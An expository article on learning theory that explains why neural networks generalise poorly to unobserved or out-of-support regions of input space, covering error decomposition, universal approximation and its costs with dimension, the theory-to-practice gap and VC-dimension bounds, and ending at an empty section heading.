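# Why neural networks generalise poorly to unobserved regions of input space: capacity, VC dimension and scarce training data

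## Unobserved regions of input space and the sources of prediction error

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Generalisation is the fitted network's accuracy on inputs outside those examples. Networks often generalise well to inputs that resemble the examples and badly to inputs that do not. Poor generalisation has three common explanations: the network was too small for the task, there were too few examples, or no examples came from the part of the input space that mattered. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

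*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) gives the usual view that flexible methods excel where training data are dense and often degrade quickly beyond the range of the data. However, *Into the danger zone* (2026) points to a growing body of work in scientific computing in which trained networks stay accurate much further outside the training data than pessimistic guarantees imply, and it derives error rates for certain very smooth functions in that region. An explanation of poor extrapolation has to be consistent with these results.

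In handwritten digit recognition, a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and so a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The network has to imitate the target function, which is the rule that gives the right output for every such point. The network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). A network class is the set of all functions that one architecture, with a fixed number of layers and units, can compute as its weights vary. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes, a result known as the universal approximation theorem.

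A loss function scores each prediction against the right answer, for instance by the squared difference. The training error is the average loss over the training samples, and gradient descent lowers it by changing the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. But users care about the loss on new inputs. To analyse it mathematically, Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, make the standard assumption that the training samples are drawn independently from a single probability distribution and that new inputs will come from the same distribution. The true error is the expected loss under this training distribution. The distribution's support is the part of the input space where it can produce samples. Inputs are in-distribution if they are drawn from the training distribution and out-of-distribution if they are drawn from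 a different one.

### Where samples are missing

A finite sample leaves nearly all of the input space empty, and the unobserved regions are of three kinds. The first is the gaps between neighbouring samples, which shrink as sampling continues. The second is areas inside the support of the input distribution that are so improbable that a sample of ordinary size puts few or no points there. The third is everything outside the support.

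If a region has probability p, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this is 37% with a thousand samples and about 1 in 22,000 with ten thousand. For p = 0, it is 100% for any number of samples. More data from the same source will therefore eventually fill the gaps and the thinly sampled areas, but will never reach an area outside the support.

A region of input space where data rarely occurs contributes little to the true error. Petersen and Zech illustrate this with an imagined database of coffee ratings from people who never buy coffee costing less than one euro. A model cannot learn the quality of cheap coffee from this data, but this barely affects the true error because the same people will keep avoiding cheap coffee. The model could have a true error close to zero and still be wrong about every coffee under one euro, which becomes a problem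 when someone with different shopping habits uses it.

### The sources of error

Learning theory divides the true error of a trained network into parts. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four functions. Call them b, the best of all possible predictors; c, the best one in the network class; m, the member of the class with the lowest training error; and t, the network that training actually returns. With E for the true error, averaged over random draws of the training set,

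E(t) − E(b) = (E(c) − E(b)) + (E(m) − E(c)) + (E(t) − E(m)).

Here E(c) − E(b) is the approximation error, which arises because the class does not contain the best predictor. E(m) − E(c) is the estimation error, which arises from choosing a predictor within the class using a finite sample. E(t) − E(m) is the optimisation error, which arises because gradient descent usually stops before reaching the lowest training error.

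A larger class has a smaller approximation error but tends to have a larger estimation error. It has more capacity, meaning it can fit more labellings or functions (the VC dimension is one measure of this), so more of its members will fit the sample by chance. More samples reduce the estimation error. In the classical results that Bottou and Bousquet cite, the excess error shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n.

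All three terms are differences in E, which is an average under the distribution that supplied the training data. If all three are zero, the network is as good as the best possible predictor under that distribution, but its outputs in a region of zero probability could still be anything. If the inputs encountered in use follow a different distribution, there is a fourth source of error, which is the difference between the network's error under the new distribution and its error under the old one.

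*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) bounds this difference for binary classifiers. In its first theorem, the error under the new distribution is at most the sum of the error under the old one, a distance between the two distributions, and a term for any disagreement about the correct labels. The distance is twice the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. If a tenth of the new inputs come from outside the old support and the rest follow the old distribution, the distance is 0.2. If the supports do not overlap, the distance is 2, and the bound is uninformative because a classifier's error cannot exceed 1.

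When the bound is empty, a low error under the training distribution gives no assurance that the classifier will be right in the new region, though it may happen to be right throughout. Ben-David and colleagues consider the distance too strict and then use a finer one that counts only the kinds of error a given class can make.

### A pendulum

The fourth source of error matters a great deal for dynamics models, which are learned functions that predict a system's next state from its current state and any action taken. Repeatedly feeding a model its own output produces a multi-step prediction called a rollout, which can easily reach states absent from the recorded data.

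The state of a weight swinging on a rigid rod is its angle θ from the vertical and the rate at which θ changes. The force pulling the weight back towards the bottom is proportional to sin(θ). Suppose an engineer who does not know this records only swings of up to 0.5 radians (29 degrees) and models the force with the line y = θ. At 0.5 radians, sin(θ) is 0.479, so the line is about 4% too high, and the error is smaller at smaller angles. At 2.5 radians (143 degrees, with the weight well above the pivot), sin(θ) is 0.60, so the line gives about four times the true force. A rollout from that angle also gets the timing wrong. With the line, every swing takes the same time, but a real pendulum released at 2.5 radians takes about 1.64 times as long as in a small swing. The line was picked by hand as an illustration and is not the measured output of a trained network.

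The line's 4% error is approximation error, since no line can follow a sine exactly. But a richer class of functions does not by itself correct the prediction at 2.5 radians. The cubic θ − θ³/6 stays within 0.06% of sin(θ) over the whole recorded range, about eighty times closer than the line, yet at 2.5 radians it gives −0.10, a force in the wrong direction. Countless other curves fit the recorded swings just as well but differ at large angles. The learner's choice among them depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. A physicist who already knows that the force is a multiple of sin(θ) needs only one good measurement at a small angle to predict the force at large angles.

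In *Stretched and measured neural predictions of complex network dynamics*, Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin (2024) independently trained ten networks to reproduce cos(2x) from 50 samples with x between −2 and 2, then evaluated them from −5 to 5. The spread among the ten predictions grew outside the training range. Disagreement within such a set of networks trained on the same task, called an ensemble, can serve as an estimate of uncertainty. Agreement is weaker evidence because, as they warn, an ensemble can give a very wrong prediction with high certainty. They also observe that neither the universal approximation theorems nor statistical learning theory offers any guarantee when the test inputs have a different support from the training inputs.

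### The dispute over the word "extrapolation"

Prediction outside the support of the training distribution is also called extrapolation. *Is Self-Supervised Pretraining Good for Extrapolation in Molecular Property Prediction?* (2023), crediting Xu and colleagues (2021), defines extrapolation error as the expected loss on inputs outside that support. A rival definition uses the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Under this definition, a network interpolates when a new input lies in the hull and extrapolates when it does not. According to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), Courrieu first used the hull in 1994 to mark out where a feed-forward network's predictions are valid.

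Under the geometric definition, nearly all prediction in high dimensions is extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of N earlier points goes to zero unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is roughly eleven trillion for d = 100. With fewer samples, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull, even though it comes from the same distribution as the others.

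Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues randomly picked some of the 512 internal features that a standard image network computes, and checked how many test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with ten features, 26% with twenty and 1% with thirty. The result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds all the data, so few test images may fall inside the hull even if the data lie on a one-dimensional curve, provided the curve bends through many dimensions. Since networks classify such images very well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a network generalises.

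Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but objects to the choice of space. Two units might respond to a single quantity, each most strongly at its own preferred value. A test value halfway between two training values of that quantity is inside their convex hull. But when the activity of one unit is plotted against that of the other, the path between the two training points is curved, so the test point lies off the straight segment that joins them. A layer of units may therefore only appear to be high-dimensional.

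To check this on trained networks, Bonnasse-Gahot took image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 units and compressed that layer's activity with an autoencoder, a second network that passes its input through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstructs it. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. Most test images lay in the hull of the training images in this compressed space, but not in the raw 128-unit layer.

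With a bottleneck of sixteen numbers, only about half of them did, so hull membership could be compared with distance to the nearest training example. Distance was the better predictor of a correct classification. An image outside the hull but near a training example was likely to be classified correctly, while an image inside the hull but far from every training example was more prone to error. Fully connected networks trained on small colour photographs did not follow this pattern for some measures of distance, though these networks performed poorly anyway.

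The two sides disagree about what to call the behaviour of a working network, but they agree that the hull is a poor guide to its accuracy. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) report similar evidence from physics in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, which studied learned models of the forces between atoms. Every test case lay inside the training hull when the atoms' surroundings were described by only two numbers, but almost none did with ten to twenty numbers. This held even for a cluster of 13 gold atoms that never rearranged itself during the simulation. The force error was instead related to the local density of training points and rose where that density was low, although the exact relationship varied with the system and the model. One would expect this if thin sampling, rather than being outside the hull, causes the error.

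In their image experiments, Balestriero and colleagues and Bonnasse-Gahot both used ordinary test sets drawn from the same source as the training data, so their results concern gaps and thinly sampled areas, not inputs outside the support. Conversely, a point can lie inside the hull but outside the support. If the training data record a pendulum only near the bottom and near the top, an angle of 1.5 radians is one such point. The support is the better boundary for describing where a network has evidence to go on, so from here on "extrapolation" means prediction outside the support unless a source defines the word differently.

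Test data labelled "out-of-distribution" by rule of thumb can still lie in regions that the training data cover well. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) set up more than 700 tasks in which they withheld a whole group of materials, such as every compound of one element, and trained on the rest. One model, a neural network that works on the graph of bonds between atoms, predicted formation energy with an R² above 0.95 (1 would be perfect) in 85% of the tasks that left out a single element in one large database. Most of the withheld materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. The tasks with poor predictions contained mainly materials outside those regions, and for them a larger training set improved the predictions little and sometimes made them worse.

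## Theorems on what networks can represent, and at what cost

A network can be accurate throughout an unobserved region only if the class of functions it can represent includes one close to the target there. The universal approximation theorem gives the conditions under which a large enough class includes such a function, and later theorems give the size required. These results don't involve training samples, so they concern only approximation error.

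### The universal approximation theorem

A network with one hidden layer of m units computes a function of the form

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where σ is the fixed nonlinear function inside each unit and the a's, w's and b's are the weights. Let K be a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs in d dimensions, let g be any continuous real-valued function on K, and let ε be any positive tolerance. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then there are a finite m and a choice of weights for which

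|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in K.

The theorem bounds the sup-norm error, the largest error anywhere in K. A network that meets the bound is therefore also accurate in the gaps between samples, wherever the samples lie.

In 1989 George Cybenko published a proof for units whose output rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White published another that year. In 1993 Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken extended the result to any σ that is not a polynomial. It excludes polynomials because a sum of degree-five polynomials, for example, has degree at most five, however many units contribute to it.

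Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, sketches a short proof for d dimensions that starts with exponential units, exp(w·x). The product of two such units is another, because exp(w·x) exp(v·x) = exp((w + v)·x), so sums of exponential units are closed under multiplication as well as addition. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which generalises the fact that polynomials can approximate any continuous curve on an interval, then implies that these sums can approximate any continuous function on K arbitrarily closely. Each exponential is a function of the single number w·x, so the proof finishes by approximating it with σ units in one dimension and substituting the result.

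Continuity matters because the theorem bounds the worst error. Sutherland's example of a discontinuous target is a step from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Any continuous function is off by at least about a half somewhere near the jump. But a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a short interval is wrong only within that interval. The probability of an input landing there goes to zero as the interval shrinks, so the true error can go to zero even though the sup-norm error cannot.

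### Building the network in one dimension

For ReLU units and a single input, one can write the network down. Take a continuous g on the interval from 0 to 1. Because the interval is compact, there is a distance δ such that g changes by at most ε between any two points no further apart than δ. Cut the interval into N equal pieces of width h = 1/N ≤ δ, with endpoints xₖ = kh, and let sₖ be the slope of the straight line that joins the curve's values at the two ends of piece k. The network is

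f(x) = g(0) + s₀ ReLU(x) + (s₁ − s₀) ReLU(x − x₁) + … + (s_{N−1} − s_{N−2}) ReLU(x − x_{N−1}).

The unit for xₖ outputs zero to the left of xₖ and a rising ramp to the right, so it only changes the slope of f from sₖ₋₁ to sₖ at xₖ. The graph of f therefore passes through every chosen point on the curve and is straight between neighbouring points. Within each piece, f(x) lies between the values of g at the two ends. Both values are within ε of g(x), so f(x) is too, which proves the theorem for this case.

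On a piece of length h from a to b, the straight line equals g at both ends. If g has a second derivative, the difference between g and the line at any x in between is g″(ξ)(x − a)(x − b)/2 for some point ξ in the piece. The product (x − a)(b − x) is largest in the middle, where it is h²/4, so the error is at most max|g″| h²/8.

The pendulum's force, sin(θ) for angles from −π to π, has a second derivative no larger than 1. A tolerance of 0.01 then requires h ≤ √0.08, or about 0.283 radians, so the approximation needs 23 pieces. Sutherland proves a similar result with threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1 and so produce a staircase instead of connected straight lines. The staircase's error is proportional to h rather than h², so the same tolerance requires 629 steps.

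### How the cost grows with dimension

The same idea works with d inputs if one lays a grid over the region and approximates the target by a flat piece in each cell. The error is still proportional to h², where h is the cell width, so h has to be proportional to √ε. A unit cube holds (1/h)^d cells, so the number of pieces is of order ε^(−d/2).

| Tolerance ε | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
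| 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1 million | 10²⁰ |

These figures leave out constants that depend on the target's curvature and on d. For example, fitting flat pieces together without gaps requires cutting each cell into simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles, and a standard method produces d! of them per cell. The growth matters more than these constants. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number of pieces by 1.4 in one dimension, by 2.8 in three and by 32 in ten. A robot arm with seven joints has a fourteen-dimensional state, an angle and a speed for each joint, so a tolerance of 0.01 would take about a hundred trillion pieces.

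This exponential growth is the curse of dimensionality, and it does not come from joining the points clumsily. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, state that the error of piecewise-linear approximation with N adjustable values shrinks as N^(−2/d), and no faster for the hardest functions with two derivatives. With r derivatives and polynomial pieces of high enough degree, the rate is N^(−r/d), so a very smooth target needs far fewer values. For targets that are merely continuous, which need more, Sutherland describes a ReLU network with about 1/δ^d units, where δ is again the distance over which the target changes by at most ε. If the target's slope is at most 1, this is ε^(−d), or 10²⁰ units for a tolerance of 0.01 in ten dimensions, and even then the construction controls only the average error. Sutherland adds that a network for arbitrary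 continuous functions cannot avoid the exponential dependence on d.

### Yarotsky's bounds for ReLU networks

Unlike a grid, whose cells are fixed in advance, a network can put its creases wherever they are most useful. Dmitry Yarotsky worked out how much this can help. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (Achour, Foucault and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results for a Hölder ball of smoothness s, which is roughly the set of functions whose derivatives up to order s stay below a fixed bound. For a ReLU network with W weights in L layers, the worst error over this set is at least of order (LW)^(−s/d), up to logarithmic factors. Yarotsky and later co-workers constructed networks that attain this rate.

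For s = 2 and a fixed number of layers, the rate is W^(−2/d), the same as for the grid. If the number of layers grows in proportion to W, the rate improves to W^(−4/d). The number of weights needed for a tolerance ε is then of order ε^(−d/4), so a tolerance of 0.01 in ten dimensions takes about 100,000 weights instead of 10 billion, although the exponent still grows with d.

Tolerating large errors in a small part of the domain does not help either. Achour and colleagues proved lower bounds for L^p errors, which average over the domain, and for Hölder balls the rate is the same as for worst-case error. The most recent refinement, *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026), gives the exact rate for networks with bounded weights, with a matching lower bound, and shows that letting the weights grow polynomially with the network's width does not improve the rate.

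The saving from depth relies on bit extraction, in which a single weight stores many pieces of information in its binary digits and successive layers read them off. Achour and colleagues recall a result, based on work from 1989, that rules out any rate better than W^(−s/d) if the weights have to vary continuously with the target. The deep construction must therefore sometimes change its weights abruptly in response to a tiny change in the target, and one would not expect gradient descent to do this.

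Mao and Xu therefore measure a network's size in bits rather than in weights. In their analysis of the deep construction, storing each weight with a number of digits proportional to N² is enough, where N is the number of weights. The total storage B is then proportional to N³, and the error falls as B^(−2r/(3d)). Polynomials achieve B^(−r/d) apart from a logarithmic factor, and no method can do better than B^(−r/d) for these functions. Mao and Xu caution that a better construction might need fewer digits than theirs. They also give an extreme example of how counting weights can mislead. A formula with only three adjustable numbers, made of two cosines and a rounding operation, can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, but the three numbers need more and more digits as the approximation improves.

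### Barron's class

Andrew Barron found in 1993 that this growth is much less severe for some functions. His original condition was that the high-frequency waves must be weak enough when the Fourier transform writes the function as a sum of waves. Mao and Xu use a closely related definition, in which the class consists of averages, possibly over infinitely many terms, of single network units with limited weights.

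Such functions need few units because, if g is an average of infinitely many units, we can approximate it by averaging n of them drawn at random. The typical error is proportional to 1/√n, and the exponent does not depend on the dimension of x. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 10,000 units in any number of dimensions. For ReLU units, the sharp rate is n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)), which reduces to the familiar n^(−2) in one dimension. In ten dimensions, it lowers the count to about 1,200, ignoring constants.

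Whether this overcomes the curse of dimensionality depends on how the class is described. Mao and Xu argue that it does not, because the condition for belonging to the class becomes stricter as d grows. Describing a member of Barron's class for ReLU units to a given accuracy takes about as many bits as describing a function with (d + 3)/2 derivatives. In ten dimensions that is between six and seven derivatives, and polynomials reach the same rate for functions that smooth.

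But two classes of equal size need not contain the same functions. A single ReLU unit belongs to Barron's class, even though its slope jumps along a crease and it therefore falls far short of six derivatives. A network represents that crease exactly with one unit, whatever its direction, while a grid may need a great many cells along it. Networks therefore have an advantage for targets made up of such features, but Yarotsky's bounds still apply to an arbitrary function with two derivatives in ten dimensions.

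### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not apply to inputs outside K. For example, the 23-piece network for the pendulum is within 0.01 of sin(θ) at every angle from −π to π. Beyond π no further unit switches on, so the output continues in a straight line with a slope of about −0.99. At θ = 2π, where the weight has gone over the top and returned to the bottom, the true value is 0 but the network gives −3.10. Choosing a larger K can fix this, but it requires values of the target in the added region.

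The theorem also does not give a way to find the weights. The construction above derives them from a target function that is known everywhere, whereas training uses only a finite sample. Sutherland points out that finding the weights with the lowest training error is NP-hard in general, even for one ReLU unit with squared loss, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The constructions for many dimensions also use very large weights, which may be quite unlike those of a trained network. Universality is not unique to neural networks, since large enough decision trees have it too.

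Finally, the theorem omits the number of samples needed. Prakash and Klasky (2026), in *Structure-preserving variational neural fields*, discuss this omission for latent dynamics models, which compress a physical simulation into a few numbers and predict how those numbers change over time. The theorem guarantees an accurate network if one could train on every possible setting of the physical system, but each setting requires an expensive simulation or experiment. Prakash and Klasky call it an existence result, with no guarantee about optimisation, sample complexity or generalisation from a finite data set.

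### The gap between approximation and sampling

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, showed that a function can take many samples to learn even if a network with few weights can represent it. This differs from polynomials, for which having few unknown coefficients means that few samples are enough. Adcock and Dexter had already found in experiments that common training algorithms fall short of the theoretical approximation rates, and had named the shortfall the theory-to-practice gap.

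The proof concerns a class of functions that networks approximate well by definition. A function on the d-dimensional unit cube belongs to the class U^α if, for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights is within n^(−α) of it in the sup norm. The definition also limits the number of layers and the size of the weights. A large α means the error drops quickly as the network grows.

An algorithm, in this setting, is any rule that takes the values of the target at m points and returns a function. It may pick the points at random, the values are free of noise, and there is no limit on computing time. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training, is one such rule. Grohs and Voigtlaender asked for the largest β such that some algorithm guarantees an error of order m^(−β) for every function in U^α. In the sup norm, with weights of bounded size and at most L layers (where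 L is at least 3), the answer is

β = (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋),

where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. This is less than 1/d however large α is, so a guaranteed error of ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples. With ten inputs, three layers and α = 1, β is 1/20. Halving the error then takes a network with twice as many weights, but about a million times as many samples (2²⁰). If the number of layers has no limit, β is zero.

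The proof places a narrow spike between the samples. Three ReLU units can make a tent, a function that rises to a peak and falls again on a short interval and is zero elsewhere. In d dimensions, the construction adds one tent per coordinate, subtracts d − 1, and uses a second hidden layer to clip the result to between 0 and 1. The tents sum to more than d − 1 only where all of them are near their peaks, so the spike is confined to a small cube.

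If we divide the unit cube into at least 2m equal cells, the m samples can touch spikes in at most m of them, so at least half of the cells could hold a spike that every sample misses. We put a spike in one of those cells, pointing either up or down. In both cases the algorithm receives m zeros and returns the same function, so its error must be at least the height of the spike in one of the two cases.

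The spike's maximum height determines the rate. Narrow spikes are steep, and a network with bounded weights needs more units to produce a steeper slope, so the spike must get lower as it gets narrower to stay in U^α. Its width is proportional to m^(−1/d), and its height is a constant times the width raised to the power α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋). Since this power is below 1, the height shrinks proportionally less than the width.

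A class defined by smoothness restricts spikes much more tightly. If the first α derivatives are bounded, a spike can be no higher than its width to the power α, up to a constant, so a narrow spike must be very low when α is large. This is why polynomials have no gap between the approximation rate and the best rate from samples. In such a smoothness class, both rates are α/d when the polynomials have as many coefficients as there are samples.

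The gap is smaller for the average squared error (the L² norm), because a narrow spike occupies little volume. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that β is then at most 3/2 for any α, and that some algorithm achieves a rate close to 1/2 when α is large, regardless of dimension. They did not show that such an algorithm can run in a reasonable time. The gap remains when depth is limited, as long as there are at least three layers. It also remains under weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights.

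These results describe the worst case over the whole class, and Grohs and Voigtlaender assume that nothing is known about the target except that networks approximate it well. An engineer with reason to believe that a force varies smoothly can rule out most of the spikes, and the bound no longer applies. However, the theorem allows samples from anywhere in the cube. If a whole region cannot be sampled, a bump inside it does not have to become narrower as samples accumulate elsewhere, so the worst-case error in that region stays the same for any number of samples.

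Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, tightened the result for average errors and simplified the proof. For the L^p norm, in which one averages the p-th power of the error and then takes the p-th root, they obtained

β ≤ 1/p + (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊L/2⌋).

For p = 2 and many dimensions, the limit falls from 3/2 to nearly 1/2, the rate at which the error of a simple random average shrinks. Whether the bound can be lowered further is an open problem.

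The proof uses a single spike at a random position instead of a grid of spikes. Suppose each of N samples is surrounded by a cube that extends N^(−1/d)/4 from the sample in both directions along every axis. These cubes cover at most 2^(−d) of the unit cube's volume, so a random point is very likely to lie outside them all. With a million samples in ten dimensions, the cubes extend 0.063 in each direction, and at least 99.9% of the unit cube lies outside them.

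Grohs and colleagues showed that the gap also exists for neural operators, which are networks whose input is an entire function, such as the temperature along a rod. Researchers use them to predict how a physical field will change. Such an input has infinitely many dimensions, so the term with 1/d disappears and the rate for average errors is at most 1/p, however quickly the approximation error falls with network size. If the error must be small for every input function in a compact set, the best possible rate is zero, so no algorithm can guarantee that the error shrinks like any fixed power of the number of samples.

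## Theorems on VC dimension: what a network class can fit and what a sample certifies

Functions in a class can agree on every training sample and differ elsewhere, so a function that fits the samples may still be wrong on other inputs. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a theory that bounds how far a binary classifier's true error can exceed its training error, and therefore also bounds the estimation error. The theory's central quantity, the VC dimension, also limits which functions a class can approximate, so it links estimation error to approximation error.

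### One sample, many classifiers

If someone fixes a classifier before seeing any data, its training error on n independent samples is an average of n independent zeros and ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average is more than ε away from the true error is at most 2exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 samples, the training error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with probability at least 95%.

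Training breaks this assumption because it uses the sample to choose the classifier. Among enough bad classifiers, one will do well on the sample by luck. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, starts with the simplest remedy, which is to control the gap for all classifiers together. In a class of M classifiers, the probability that at least one has a gap above ε is at most M times the bound for a single classifier. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no gap exceeds

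√((ln(2M) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For a million classifiers and 10,000 samples, this bound is 3.0 percentage points at δ = 0.05, only 1.6 more than for a single classifier. A class has uniform convergence when the training error is close to the true error for every function in the class at once.

A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, so this formula is useless for it. But there are only 2^n ways to assign two labels to n inputs, and classifiers that assign them the same labels have the same training error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted labellings instead of classifiers.

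### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of m inputs if it can label them in all 2^m ways. For example, the class of classifiers that draw a straight line across the plane and label one side 1 and the other 0 shatters the three corners of a triangle. A line can leave all three corners on one side or separate any one from the other two, and either side can be labelled 1, which gives all eight labellings.

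Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the diagonals cross. If three of the points lie in a row, no line separates the middle one from its two neighbours.

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, so it is 3 for lines in the plane. The class needs to shatter only one set of that size, so the dimension is still 3 even though lines cannot shatter three collinear points.

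Classifiers with flat boundaries in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, which is also their number of weights, counting the constant. For other classes the two numbers can differ. The classifiers that output 1 where sin(ax) is positive have one weight, a, but infinite VC dimension, because the decimal digits of a/π can encode any labelling of the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, with one digit per input.

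The usual activation functions do not behave like this. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (2026) covers networks built from functions in an o-minimal structure, a setting in which every definable subset of the line is a finite union of points and intervals. In one dimension, if every classifier in a class assigns the label 0 on at most K intervals, the class cannot shatter 2K + 1 points, because alternating labels that start with 0 would require K + 1 separate intervals. A sine wave on the whole line crosses zero infinitely often, so it falls outside this setting.

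### From labellings to a bound on the error

The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any m points. For a class with VC dimension k, it equals 2^m for m up to k. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits it beyond that point:

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k) ≤ (em/k)^k for m > k,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. With k = 3, a class can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly 10³⁰ labellings of 100 points. An infinite class with finite VC dimension therefore behaves much like a finite one whose size grows as a polynomial in the number of samples.

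The resulting uniform convergence bound adds √(2 ln Π(n)/n) to the training error, together with a small term for the confidence level. Petersen and Zech give the version with the Sauer–Shelah bound already inserted. With probability at least 1 − δ over n samples, where n is at least k, every classifier in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √(2k ln(en/k)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For lines in the plane, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to 8.6 percentage points.

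The bound holds for any distribution, provided the training samples and the new inputs both come from it. Zhao's proof sketch replaces each classifier's true error with its error on an imagined second sample of n points. It then pairs the points of the two samples, and a coin toss for each pair decides which point counts as training and which as test. Swapping the two points leaves all the probabilities unchanged because both come from the same distribution. Only the labels on these 2n points matter, so the proof needs to sum the probabilities of failure over at most Π(2n) labellings. If the test points came from a different distribution, the swap would change the probabilities and the proof would fail. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee outside the support of the training distribution, and bounds for a changed distribution need further assumptions.

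### How tight the bound is

For a classifier that makes no training errors, the bound on excess error improves from order √((k/n) ln(n/k)) to order (k/n) ln(n/k). *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) proves that no better rate holds for all distributions, even when the classifiers are lines in the plane.

The logarithm comes from the widest gap between samples. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly at random from a circle and the correct label is always 1. With 10,000 samples, the average gap between neighbours is 0.01% of the circle, but the widest is about 0.1%. A line can separate the widest gap from the rest of the circle, and a classifier that labels only that gap 0 fits every sample but has a true error of about 0.1%.

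Kontorovich and Larsen showed that the logarithm disappears for lines that must pass through the origin. Such a line can only rotate, so the region where it disagrees with the correct line is a pair of opposite wedges that widen as it turns away. A line that fits the sample can have an error above ε only if the sample missed one of two fixed pairs of wedges, one for each direction of rotation. Each pair has probability at least ε, so the chance that a sample of n points misses either pair is at most 2(1 − ε)^n. With 10,000 points and 95% confidence, every line through the origin that fits the sample has an error below 0.04%.

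These guarantees hold even for the worst classifier that fits the sample. A particular learning algorithm may do better, and Kontorovich and Larsen cite several whose guarantees avoid the logarithm for any class with finite VC dimension.

An algorithm can learn a class under every distribution only if the class has finite VC dimension. Zhao credits this result to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. Suppose a class shatters a set of 2n points, inputs are drawn uniformly from this set, and a coin toss fixes each point's label. A learner with n samples sees at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the rest, so its expected error is at least 25%. If the VC dimension is infinite, such a set exists for every n. The unseen points lie inside the support of the input distribution.

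Petersen and Zech give a version for classes of finite VC dimension k. For every learning algorithm trained on n samples, there is a distribution on which its error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by more than √(k/(320n)), with probability at least 1/64. When k = n, this bound is about 5.6 percentage points. The distribution may be unusual, so the theorem rules out a universal guarantee but does not imply failure on a given task.

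### Real-valued outputs

A dynamics model predicts numbers, such as a speed, not labels. To define the pseudodimension, we give each input its own threshold and label the prediction "above" or "not above" it. The pseudodimension is the largest m for which there are m inputs and m thresholds such that every pattern of these labels is produced by some function in the class.

The straight lines y = ax + b have pseudodimension 2. They can take any two values at two inputs, so they produce all four patterns. At three inputs they cannot produce all eight patterns, whatever the thresholds. If the middle threshold is on or above the line through the outer two, any straight line that exceeds it must also exceed at least one of the outer two. If the middle threshold is below that line, any straight line that exceeds both outer thresholds must also exceed the middle one.

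Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) explain in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the pseudodimension gives similar uniform convergence results, and that their bounds on the VC dimension of networks also apply to it. The related fat-shattering dimension requires the function's output to be at least a margin γ above or below each threshold, so it ignores differences in output that are too small to matter.

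### Bounds for ReLU networks

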